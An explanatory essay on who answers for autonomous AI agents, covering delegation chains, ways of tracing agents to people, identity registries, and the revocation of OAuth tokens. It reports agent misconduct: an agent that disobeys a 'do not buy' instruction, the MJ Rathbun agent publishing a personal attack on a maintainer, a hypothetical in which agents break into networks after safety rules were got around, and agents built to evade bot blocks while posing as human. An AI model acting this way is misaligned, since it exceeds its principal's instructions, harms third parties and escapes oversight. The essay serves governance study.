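# Accountability for autonomous AI agents and permissions that cannot be withdrawn

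## What it means to delegate to an agent and to hold someone answerable

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying goods, writing code or sending messages, with little human input at each step. People and firms give agents permission to spend money, sign in to accounts and hire other agents. Lawyers, computer scientists and ethicists are still working out who is answerable when an agent does harm, and how far anyone can withdraw those permissions. The broadest concern is that society will come to depend on systems that are answerable to no one.

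Being an agent is a matter of degree. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), proposed four scales: how hard the goal is, how complex the surroundings are, how well the system copes with surprises, and how much it can do without supervision. In a podcast summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared these qualities to dials that run from 0 towards 11.

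An agent can act by itself, whereas a chatbot's advice has no effect until a person acts on it. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The order can go through because the user approved shopping access weeks earlier. That approval lets the agent present a token, a digital credential that a service accepts as proof of permission. The retailer checks the token, finds that it is still valid, and ships the shirt. The instruction not to buy stays in the agent provider's systems, so the retailer never sees it.

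Consumer products still require a person to approve an agent's spending. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, agents can pay merchants only if the user approves each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval each time is little more than a faster checkout button. Payment systems have always rested on the assumption that a human decides at the moment of payment, which is no longer true once users approve an instruction in advance and leave the purchases to the agent.

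### The bakery

Suppose a bakery owner lets an agent spend up to 500 euros a week on supplies. The agent hires a second agent to compare prices, picks a mill from the results and places a standing order for flour, so that the mill delivers and collects payment every week.

The owner is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Delegation means giving an agent authority to act for a principal within stated limits. A permission is a specific thing the agent may do, as distinct from what it is able to do. For example, an agent with the password to the owner's email could write to the landlord about the rent, but the owner has told it only to buy supplies. The price-comparing agent is a sub-agent because it receives its task and authority from another agent. A delegation chain is the whole sequence, in this case from the owner through both agents to the service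 that takes the order or moves the money.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation hands over authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job, so someone has to account for the outcome. It recommends that each agent pass on only the part of its authority that the smaller task requires. The bakery's sub-agent, for example, needs access to price lists but not to the bakery's money.

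An agent can also stay within its spending limit and still fail its owner, for example by spending 450 euros on rye flour when the bakery sells only white bread. In Wagman's example, an agent with a budget of 5,000 dollars for a family holiday books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend. The user authorised the payments and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point under Indian contract law, using the example of a public department whose agent may refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. A refund below that ceiling is within the agent's authority even when it rests on a false premise, and the citizen who receives it has dealt with the department in the ordinary way. Wagman would therefore write the purpose into the instruction, along with the trade-offs the user accepts and the cases in which the agent must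 stop and ask.

### Taking back a permission, and undoing what it did

Revocation means withdrawing a permission so that the agent can no longer use it. Reversal means undoing the effects of something the agent has already done. A bakery owner who revokes the 500-euro permission on Thursday stops the agent's later purchases, but the flour that arrived on Tuesday is still in the storeroom, and the mill may still regard the standing order as a contract.

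*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, separates ownership from delegation. Ownership ties an agent to a responsible human, while delegation gives the agent a right to act that expires after a fixed period and can be ended early if the agent misbehaves. The separation is useful because a person can remain answerable for last week's purchases after the agent's permission to make them has expired. According to Luitel, the AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill of July 2026, defines a "custodial user agent" as one that acts for a user under authority that is transparent, documented, limited and revocable.

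Stopping an agent can create new problems. Shavit and colleagues distinguish between halting one kind of action, for instance by withdrawing access to financial credentials, and shutting the agent down entirely. In their example, an agent is arranging a meeting of five people and has sent two invitations when its user shuts it down, so two people now expect a meeting that nobody is organising. They suggest preparing a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two invitees what has happened. They also want the original user to be able to stop any sub-agents the agent has started.

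Tomašev and colleagues propose tighter limits on tasks that are hard to undo, such as sending an email to an outsider, executing a trade or deleting a database, than on reversible ones such as drafting an email. When only money is at stake, a company can also promise to refund mistakes, whether or not the customer revokes the agent's permissions. In April 2026, American Express announced protection for customers when a registered agent makes an erroneous purchase (Fortune, 2026).

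Damage to a reputation is harder to repair than a financial loss. In early 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. A long personal attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its blog directly. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that it later admitted an AI tool had invented.

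The person running the agent eventually came forward, anonymously, having left it running for six days after the attack appeared. Shambaugh asked for a shutdown, and the agent's account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, went inactive. Outsiders cannot tell whether the operator withdrew the agent's passwords or turned the program off. Either way, the agent stopped posting there, which is all that revocation could have achieved, but the readers it had persuaded still believed the attack. It is also uncertain whether the agent acted alone. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that it wrote the attack without direction, 20 per cent that an operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI.

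### Accountability, blame and liability

People use "accountable" loosely, often as praise. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, gives the word a narrower, testable meaning. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, court, parliament or audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

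Scholars had disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Bovens included it because without it the actor is only supplying information. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include forums that reward good conduct, as well as ombudsmen, who in many countries can obtain redress for people but cannot punish anyone.

The definition leaves out transparency and control, which people often mistake for accountability. If the bakery's agent logs every purchase, the owner has transparency, but no one has to read the log or question what is in it. The 500-euro limit is a form of control that restricts the agent's conduct in advance, without requiring anyone to explain themselves. Engineers can build logs and limits into an agent, but a forum with the power to judge has to come from a contract, a profession or the law.

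An agent makes a poor actor in Bovens's sense, because it can explain itself on request but can hardly suffer consequences. Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, argues in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* that an agent can give reasons and simulate regret but cannot bear a sanction or repair the damage. He warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people excuse themselves by blaming the bot. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) considers how accountability affects behaviour before anything goes wrong. A scientist who runs a laboratory's computers takes care partly because a mistake could affect the scientist's own future. When an AI system makes the same mistake, the response happens among the people who deployed it. They can reconfigure the agent, and it may behave better afterwards, but by Bovens's test that is control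 rather than accountability.

Accountability can still run along a chain. In a parliamentary democracy, as Bovens describes it, voters delegate to members of parliament, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants. Each delegate answers to whoever delegated to them, so those in the middle both give account and demand it. In the bakery's chain, software holds the middle positions. The agent can query the sub-agent's price comparison and reject it, but neither has anything to lose, so we have to look to the owner or the companies that supply the agents for someone who can face consequences.

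The forum can also be someone other than the principal. A court can judge a minister it did not appoint, just as the mill may have a complaint against an agent that someone else hired. The people who need a remedy are often not the ones who granted the permission, and existing systems serve them badly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, yet the people affected rarely received notice or a way to challenge the act.

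Moral responsibility is a separate question of whether somebody deserves blame. Philosophers usually tie blame to what a person knew and could control. When a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet those conditions, they call this a responsibility gap. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise remedy it. Since an AI agent "can owe nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts it, the law has to place that duty on someone else.

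The unwanted rye flour shows how one of the three can exist without another. The owner may owe the mill for the flour without having done anything blameworthy, while a developer who skipped testing may deserve blame but owe the mill nothing. The owner's business partner can demand an explanation and leave if it is unsatisfactory, which is accountability without a court. The terms are confused partly because, as Bovens notes, French, German, Spanish and Japanese, among others, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" as distinct from "responsibility".

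### The concern as an argument

With these terms the concern becomes an argument with four premises.

1. Nobody can trace many agents to a person or organisation.
2. Principals cannot in practice withdraw permissions once they have given them.
3. Nobody clearly answers for the harm that agents do.
4. People come to depend on the agents all the same.

The conclusion is that society depends on systems answerable to no one.

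Tracing an agent to its owner may not settle who is answerable for what it did. The bakery's agent pays from the bakery's account, so the mill can easily find the owner. But in Luitel's shirt case, the retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider may each hold an accurate record without resolving the dispute. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system of signed records for purchases by agents, can document the limits the user approved, but it does not determine who bears the loss. Wagman lists five parties who could bear it: the user who gave a vague instruction, the company whose model misread it, the merchant whose own agent extracted worse terms, the platform that ranked the options and the payment provider. No rule now determines which of them is liable when an agent stays within its budget but fails to achieve its purpose. Banks may lack the facts to decide, because a bank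 can see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, a problem reported from a banking conference in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

Still, the premise that nobody clearly answers is too strong for many ordinary cases. Agency law binds a principal to acts within an agent's authority, so the bakery owner would probably have to pay the mill and then argue with the agent's supplier. The premise is more plausible where several agents trigger one another's actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes responsibility in those cases as spread across owners, users and designers, and hard to attribute clearly.

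The reverse combination, clear rules and an untraceable agent, is less stable. A law that makes operators liable does little for a victim who cannot find the operator. MJ Rathbun's operator ran it on models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did, and stayed anonymous even after coming forward. Shambaugh observed that hiring, journalism and law all assume that people can trace an act to an individual. Legal scholars call the link from an agent's act to a human "thin identity", and use "thick identity" for what distinguishes one agent from another over time.

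The premise that permissions cannot be withdrawn could be false while the other three were true. People would then depend on agents that nobody answers for, but they could end the arrangement whenever they chose. The premise could also be true without much harm to accountability, if a solvent company took responsibility for an unstoppable agent and paid for any damage it caused. Irrevocable permissions make a lack of accountability last longer and do more harm, but they do not create it.

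Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the agents people depend on are the same ones that nobody can trace or answer for. An anonymous hobbyist's coding bot may be untraceable but have few users, while the agents that millions use may come from companies that can be identified and held answerable.

Shoppers so far depend only modestly on AI agents. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) reported European research in which consumers were comfortable with advice from AI but mostly not ready to let an agent control their money. Fortune likewise described adoption of purchasing agents as relatively limited in April 2026. Firms may adopt agents sooner than shoppers do. Shavit and colleagues imagined a software company that adopts a fast but occasionally insecure coding agent, without proper checks, because it suspects that a competitor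 already has.

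## How an agent's act is traced to a person

Tracing an agent to a person depends on records that several companies hold. Suppose the mill receives an order for flour through its website and wants to know who is behind it. It would first check the web request that placed the order for an account or token. The account may lead to the operator, the person or company that runs the agent. The operator's records may lead to the principal, here the bakery owner. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home is both operator and principal. The search fails if any of these records is missing or false.

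### From a web request to a name

A web request arrives with an IP address, which shows roughly what network it came from, and usually with a user-agent string, a line of text naming the browser or program that sent it. The program's developer chooses that text, and the website cannot check it. If an agent uses the same string as Google's Chrome browser and connects through a home network, its requests look like those of an ordinary person shopping.

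When the user has logged in, the request also carries a token for the user's account. The token shows whose account it is but not whether the owner, an employee or an agent is using it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that user accounts only separate one user's AI systems from another's. If the bakery owner runs five agents from one account, the mill cannot tell which of them ordered the flour. Tokens also usually identify a user or device to a single service, so the mill cannot use a hotel-booking site's token to recognise the same agent.

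Companies have this problem with their own agents. A 2026 research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reported that 43 per cent of organisations use shared service accounts for agents and 31 per cent let agents work under a human user's identity. In 68 per cent, staff could not reliably tell agents' actions from people's in the logs. Stojan (2026) cites these figures in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* but warns that the note was AI-assisted, had no formal review and combined vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods.

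An operator can trace an act to a customer if it has logged what each customer's agent did. But many agents exist only briefly. Jai Dargan, who runs the identity-software company Hydden, told Stojan that a company checking its users every quarter will miss any agent that ran for only a minute. Dargan recommends a log that nobody can edit, stored where the agent cannot reach it. Some agents have no commercial operator. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own or rented hardware, and then no AI company has a record of the session.

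Sub-agents can make the search longer because each may run at a different company. An investigator who starts from the last agent in a delegation chain needs records from every company in the chain, and may be unable to identify the principal if even one log has been deleted.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which nearly every link between an agent's act and a person fails. In 2030, a user accepts a Claude agent's offer to speed up their home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a network-analysis service built on GPT-7. Small, cheap Qwen agents probe the router and nearby access points. Alexa, which runs the user's home devices, reports that the connection can be improved by 60 per cent and offers the technical details, which the user declines to read.

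Three months later two FBI agents come to the door. The home network has been connecting through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, using default passwords. The logs show that an agent labelled "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody acknowledges running it. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, which maintains that its AIs only relay what users supply. Nobody can examine the Qwen agents, because they were shut down months ago.

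The investigators first need thin identity, which links the act to a human. The agent's label points to a model that Anthropic makes, but Anthropic may not have given the agent its instructions. In one possible explanation from Arbel and colleagues, a single person got around the safety rules of a GPT-7 instance and told it to take over home networks through "optimisation" services. That instance started fifteen Qwen agents, which then led an innocent Claude into a trap. With thin identity, the investigators could find that person and leave the householder alone.

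The link between an agent and a person matters just as much if everyone meant well. Perhaps a MeshBoost agent wrongly reported that the contractor's network was open to the public, or a Claude sub-agent assumed it was. A court cannot ask whether somebody was careless until it knows whose agent made the mistake. Identifying that person does not make them liable, since they may have taken every reasonable precaution.

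Developers and users risk being sued for what their agents do, which gives even honest people a reason to avoid being traced. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect them, other things being equal, to prefer agents that are hard to trace. People already hide behind layers of subsidiaries, and starting another agent is far easier than setting up a company.

Thick identity means dividing the agents themselves into separate units that last over time and have coherent goals. In the story, it is unclear whether the original Claude and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen. They began identical, but each had its own task and memory. The Qwen agents may have been independent, or little more than tools of the others.

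Arbel and colleagues want a way to tell one agent from another because they think the law will have to penalise agents directly. They compare punishing only principals to punishing Wal-Mart, but not the employee, for a murder the employee committed. Wal-Mart can rarely foresee such a crime, while the employee can choose not to commit it. An agent's owner likewise cannot foresee or watch every decision, and may also be abroad, dead or unable to pay. An agent that needs money and computing power to reach its goal would avoid conduct that led to losing them, but only if the penalty fell on that agent. Arbel and colleagues propose treating companies run by AIs as the units to penalise.

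A penalty can deter an agent that feels nothing, as long as the agent chooses differently when it expects a loss. Schiavi's objection that an agent cannot bear a sanction therefore does not fully answer this argument. But the agent must exist long enough, with the same goal, for the loss to matter. A Qwen agent that runs for a few minutes has no future earnings to protect. Thick identity would therefore be most useful for long-running agents with their own resources, while thin identity is useful for any agent with a person behind it.

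### What deployed agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents how 30 agents identify themselves to others. The sample includes ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft Copilot Studio. All 30 are publicly available, general-purpose products with considerable autonomy, and either the product or its developer met a threshold for size or public interest. For each agent, the researchers recorded 45 kinds of information from websites, manuals, demos and papers published up to 31 December 2025. They did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on four of the 30.

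For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default, to users or third parties, that it was an AI. The developers of seven agents published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges, which websites could check visitors against. Six agents used Chrome-like user-agent strings and home or local IP addresses, which made them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

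The 21 agents were counted because their developers had not documented any disclosure, so some of them may still disclose what they are. The figure of six is firmer evidence of imitation because it is based on what developers openly state. BrowserUse, for example, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customers who deploy agents on them. The Index deliberately excludes small hobby projects, which may be the hardest agents to trace.

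Stojan cites a later report from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. In that report, for the third quarter of 2026, 97.7 per cent of the agent sessions Arkose considered legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose has a commercial interest in the problem, and it decided for itself which sessions were legitimate. It also counts sessions, whereas the Index counts products, so a few popular agents could account for most of the sessions without verified disclosure.

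Arkose classified 77.4 per cent of all agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9 per cent of sessions by known bots. If that is roughly right, a shop that blocked every unidentified agent would mostly turn away customers. But admitting them all may leave the shop unable to show later what happened. In Arkose's February 2026 survey of 300 business leaders, only 26 per cent were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

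### Amazon and Perplexity

A court case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerns an agent that did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Comet then sends the requests to Amazon from the user's computer. If the user has logged in, Amazon can see which customer's account is active, but not that an agent is operating it.

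Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Its complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*).

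Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order while it considered the case.

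On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person and regarded the Assistant as a tool. Since Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, the judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make it a crime for users to browse with an AI's help.

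The ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray note that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a website from its developer's servers, or for one that acts with less direction from the user. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract. The company asked the judges to reconsider, arguing, according to MLex (2026), that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

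The case then went back to the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, which Amazon says does not identify itself while browsing. An Amazon spokesperson said such applications should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

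The Ninth Circuit could name a responsible person without an identifier for the agent, because each request was tied to a customer's account and computer. In ordinary shopping, agents that carry little identifying information may therefore be less of a problem than the scarcity of disclosure suggests. An Amazon customer whose agent buys the wrong thing is easier to find than MJ Rathbun's operator, even though the shopping agent looks like a browser.

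The dispute also suggests why so few agents identify themselves. A website that can recognise an agent can block it, whether for security or to keep out a competitor. A developer who publishes an honest user-agent string may lose access to a shop that still admits a rival's agent disguised as Chrome. Developers are therefore unlikely to identify their agents voluntarily unless websites give identified agents something in return.

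### Identifiers for single agents

Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system an identifier. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one interaction history. They chose this level because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. For example, an attacker may hijack one bakery's agent while every other bakery's agent works normally, so an alert about the whole model would be too broad.

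A proposed agent ID would work like an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history. The ID would contain a unique string and attributes such as the company that runs the agent, its safety certificates and any earlier incidents. It could also record which instances created the agent and which ones it created. If one agent started a thousand others to send personalised propaganda, an investigator who caught any of them could use that record to find the original.

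Linked IDs would also have helped in the home-network story, if someone had kept the records after shutting down the Qwen agents. Chan and colleagues don't specify how long records should be kept, but they note that financial institutions must keep theirs for a fixed time.

An ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it, and an attacker could subvert one in three ways. The attacker could alter a genuine ID on its way to the recipient, which ordinary web encryption protects against. They could invent a false ID and attribute it to a trusted company, which the company can prevent by signing the IDs it issues. They could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To stop this, the company has to bind the ID to what the agent sends, and Chan and colleagues point to existing standards for attaching proof of origin to digital content.

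An agent's software can sign its web requests using RFC 9421, an internet standard for signing web messages. The developer first creates a pair of mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Before sending a request, the software uses the secret key to compute a signature over selected parts of it, such as the website's address and the time, and includes the signature with the request. The website checks the signature with the published key. The check fails if anyone has changed the signed parts or used a different secret key.

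A signature is much stronger evidence than a user-agent string, which anyone can copy. A website that verifies a signed request from ChatGPT Agent learns that OpenAI's system sent it, but would need OpenAI's records to find out which customer asked for it. Signatures also do not help trace an agent whose developer does not sign its requests.

### A registry that works like a licence plate

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a way to trace an agent to its principal without making the principal's name public. The proposal came out of a workshop in August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry. An agent would register with an independent organisation, which would record the legal person responsible for it and issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a licence plate, the identifier would reveal little by itself, but others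 could send it to the organisation to find out who is responsible.

To register the bakery's agent, the owner or the company supplying the agent would first show the registry who the owner is. The registry would then issue the identifier and store a profile of the agent. The profile would list the AI model and the agent's provider, name the bakery as principal, and record that the owner has authorised the agent to spend up to 500 euros a week on supplies. It could also include the purpose, such as "ingredients for white bread".

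The agent would present its identifier when it ordered flour. For a single sack, the mill might ignore the identifier or only confirm that it exists. Before accepting a standing order, the mill might ask the registry for the agent's authorisation and find the weekly limit. If the mill also looked up the purpose, it would have reason to question an order for 450 euros of rye flour before sending the flour. Hadfield and colleagues leave these checks to the mill, so that people put more effort into checking riskier transactions.

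Suppose the price-comparing sub-agent sends a second mill so many requests that the mill's website crashes. The second mill has no contract with the bakery and has never heard of it, but it has the identifier. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive records, including the owner's name, in escrow and release them only through a legal process. Once the second mill obtained the name through that process, it could pursue the owner.

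This works only if the sub-agent also has an identifier, with a record connecting it to the agent that hired it. Hadfield and colleagues would require the system to track agents' ancestry as they split, copy themselves and merge, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but do not say how it could. Merging seems especially awkward, since an agent formed from two others might have two principals with different limits.

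Unlike a real licence plate, which is the same wherever the car goes, a pairwise identifier in existing login standards is different for each website, so that two websites cannot combine their data about a user. If the registry follows that convention, the mill and a sugar supplier would see different identifiers for the same agent and could not reconstruct the bakery's purchases by comparing records. They would also find it harder to warn each other about an agent that had cheated one of them, unless the registry passed on the warning.

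*Who is the 'I' in AI?* argues against relying on a central registrar because agents can copy themselves and disappear within moments, across platforms that have no reason to trust the same organisation. The paper instead proposes identifiers that an agent's owner generates from a cryptographic key, with a shared ledger such as a blockchain for looking them up. Nobody has to approve a new identifier, which makes the system fast but also lets one person create many fake participants with almost no effort. The proposal therefore also ties each agent cryptographically to a human owner.

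It also proposes a defence against a fraudster who registers an agent, lets it build up a good reputation and then secretly replaces the AI model inside it. The defence is to record a fingerprint of the model and compare the agent's later behaviour with what that model should do. The same fraud could make a profile in the Hadfield registry misleading, because listing a model at registration does not prove that the agent is still running it. The mill would be wrong about how reliable the agent was, but it could still find the owner.

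### Privacy, friction and those who never register

The clearest drawback of agent IDs is the risk to privacy. An agent that books medical appointments, contacts a lawyer and buys books leaves a detailed record of its principal's life, and a registry could gather that record in one place. Hadfield and colleagues would limit what the registry collects, use pseudonyms for everyday transactions and keep sensitive records in escrow. That would be more private than showing every shop a passport, but it makes the escrow holder an attractive target for attackers. Chan and colleagues warn that a data breach could expose IDs to the public and a legal investigation could expose them to a government. Once anyone has learned a user's identity, it is hard to stop them passing it on.

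Identity checks on agents can also burden people. If a website asks only agents for identification, an agent can avoid the request by posing as a human, and the website may respond by making its human visitors prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this and would reserve strict checks for consequential acts such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. They point out that people already need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Chan and colleagues suggest that letting agents with an ID skip the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots could make disclosure more attractive.

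Neither proposal forces a criminal to register. Outsiders eventually traced the agents that broke into Hugging Face to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues expect that a malicious operator who covers their tracks would be harder to find. Licence plates deal with this problem partly because police can spot and stop a car without one, but an unregistered agent that imitates Chrome shows no visible sign that it is unregistered. The registry would therefore be most useful against careless but law-abiding people, like a bakery owner whose sub-agent crashes a website. It would still be worth having, since much of the harm may come from mistakes.

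"Know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who its customers are before it opens an account. Because the duty falls on the bank, a fraudster cannot avoid the check by failing to register somewhere else. Arbel and colleagues see thin identity as tying acts to people in much the same way as these rules tie transactions to people. For agents, the equivalent would be for banks and chip-rental companies to refuse any agent without a traceable principal. They would only need to check whoever wanted an account or computing power, not spot every agent on the internet.

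Chan and colleagues recommend a gentler start, in which services admit agents without IDs but may limit how often they can act, for example in making payments. They cite the spread of HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, as evidence that a security measure can become normal without central enforcement. Browser makers and search engines promoted it, and its security benefits became widely known. Agent IDs would need similar support from powerful companies, but companies would be harder to persuade because IDs, unlike encryption, make it easier for competitors to block their products.

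People can evade banks' identity checks by setting up shell companies that hide who owns an account, so a registry that accepts companies as principals would also have to identify the people behind them. Hadfield and colleagues think that extending identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous and that applying them uniformly would be difficult. They also warn that if ordinary payment systems become too restrictive, agents may move to cryptocurrency, where nobody has to check who is behind a wallet and a completed payment is hard to reverse.

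## How permissions are passed on, and why withdrawing them is hard

Stopping an agent takes more than knowing who is behind it. If the bakery owner wants no more rye flour, someone has to withdraw the agent's permission to buy it. How soon the withdrawal takes effect depends on which tokens the agent holds, how services check them and what the agent has already started.

### How an agent gets a token

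Most services that let software act for a person use OAuth, a family of internet standards for granting limited access without sharing a password. Suppose the mill sells its flour through an online marketplace. To connect the agent, the owner logs in to the marketplace's authorisation server, the computer that issues tokens, and approves the agent's request. The server then sends a token to the agent's software. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes such a token as expressing consent, a scope and a duration. The scope might be "order supplies" and the duration 60 minutes. The agent attaches the token to every order.

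The issuer often sends a refresh token as well. When the ordinary token, called an access token, expires, the agent's software sends the refresh token to the issuer and gets a new access token. An agent can therefore work for months on access tokens that last an hour each, without the owner approving anything again.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), an internet standard also known as RFC 7009, describes two ways a service can check an access token. The token can be a reference number that the service has to look up with the issuer on every request, or it can contain the scope and expiry time, so the service can decide without contacting the issuer. Local checking is faster and still works when the issuer is offline, but a service that never contacts the issuer cannot find out that the owner has withdrawn the permission.

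A self-contained token is also hard to amend, because its contents can't change after the issuer sends it out. If the owner lowers the weekly limit from 500 to 300 euros, a token issued before the change still carries the old limit.

### Passing part of a permission to a sub-agent

The simplest way to give a sub-agent access is to hand it a copy of the agent's own token. Most tokens work for whoever holds them, so the marketplace would accept the copy. But the marketplace could not tell the two agents apart, and the sub-agent could place orders as well as read prices.

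Token exchange, a 2020 standard (RFC 8693), avoids this. The agent's software sends its token to the issuer and requests one with a narrower scope for the sub-agent. The new token identifies the owner as the person the work is for and lists the sub-agent in a field called "act", short for actor. If the sub-agent delegates to another agent, the issuer nests one "act" field inside another, so the marketplace can read the whole delegation chain.

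*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field lists the agents but not the limits that each of them set. The issuer also fills it in alone, so there is no independent proof that the first agent agreed to the delegation. The proposal, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would add a signed record for each step, showing who delegated to whom, when and within what limits. No step could widen the limits of the one before. In the draft's example, a user lets a shopping assistant manage a cart. The assistant passes cart and inventory operations to a second agent, which allows a third agent only to check the stock of item 123.

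Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes to a token sent with every request. Five steps could add 5 kilobytes, and many web servers accept only 8 kilobytes of such data in total. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a default limit of five steps.

An agent can also narrow some tokens without contacting the issuer. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for agents that uses tokens of this kind, called macaroons. The issuer has a secret key k and a keyed hash H, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer gives the agent an identifier and the code s₀ = H(k, identifier). To restrict a sub-agent, the agent's software computes s₁ = H(s₀, "read prices only") and passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀.

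The marketplace, which has k, repeats the calculation and accepts the token if the result is s₁. The sub-agent can add another restriction by computing s₂ from s₁ in the same way, but it cannot remove "read prices only" because that would require s₀.

Narrowing a token this way is fast, but the issuer has no record of the narrowed token and cannot list it when the owner asks which tokens are still valid. The issuer can still revoke every token derived from the original, provided the services that check them reject the original's identifier.

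Narrow tokens do not by themselves limit the total that several agents can spend. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), Zhu and Wang describe an agent that may spend 100 units and replaces itself with two successors. If each successor inherits the limit of 100, neither has more authority than the original, but together they can spend 200. Similarly, two copies of the bakery's agent could spend 1,000 euros a week unless somebody tracked their combined spending.

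### What revocation does and what it misses

RFC 7009 explains how a program notifies the issuer that it no longer needs a token, for example because the user has logged out or uninstalled an app. The program that holds the token has to send this notification, and a malfunctioning agent may never do so. The owner would then have to withdraw the approval with the issuer directly, which the standard permits but does not describe.

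The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. If an issuer supports only what is required, revocation prevents the agent from getting another access token, but the current one keeps working. Revoking only the access token can be even less effective, because the issuer may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can use it to get a new access token immediately.

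A successful reply from the issuer is also weak evidence that a withdrawal worked. Lodderstedt and colleagues specify the same success code whether the issuer has just revoked the token or the token was already invalid. They call for immediate invalidation but acknowledge that some servers may learn of the revocation later than others.

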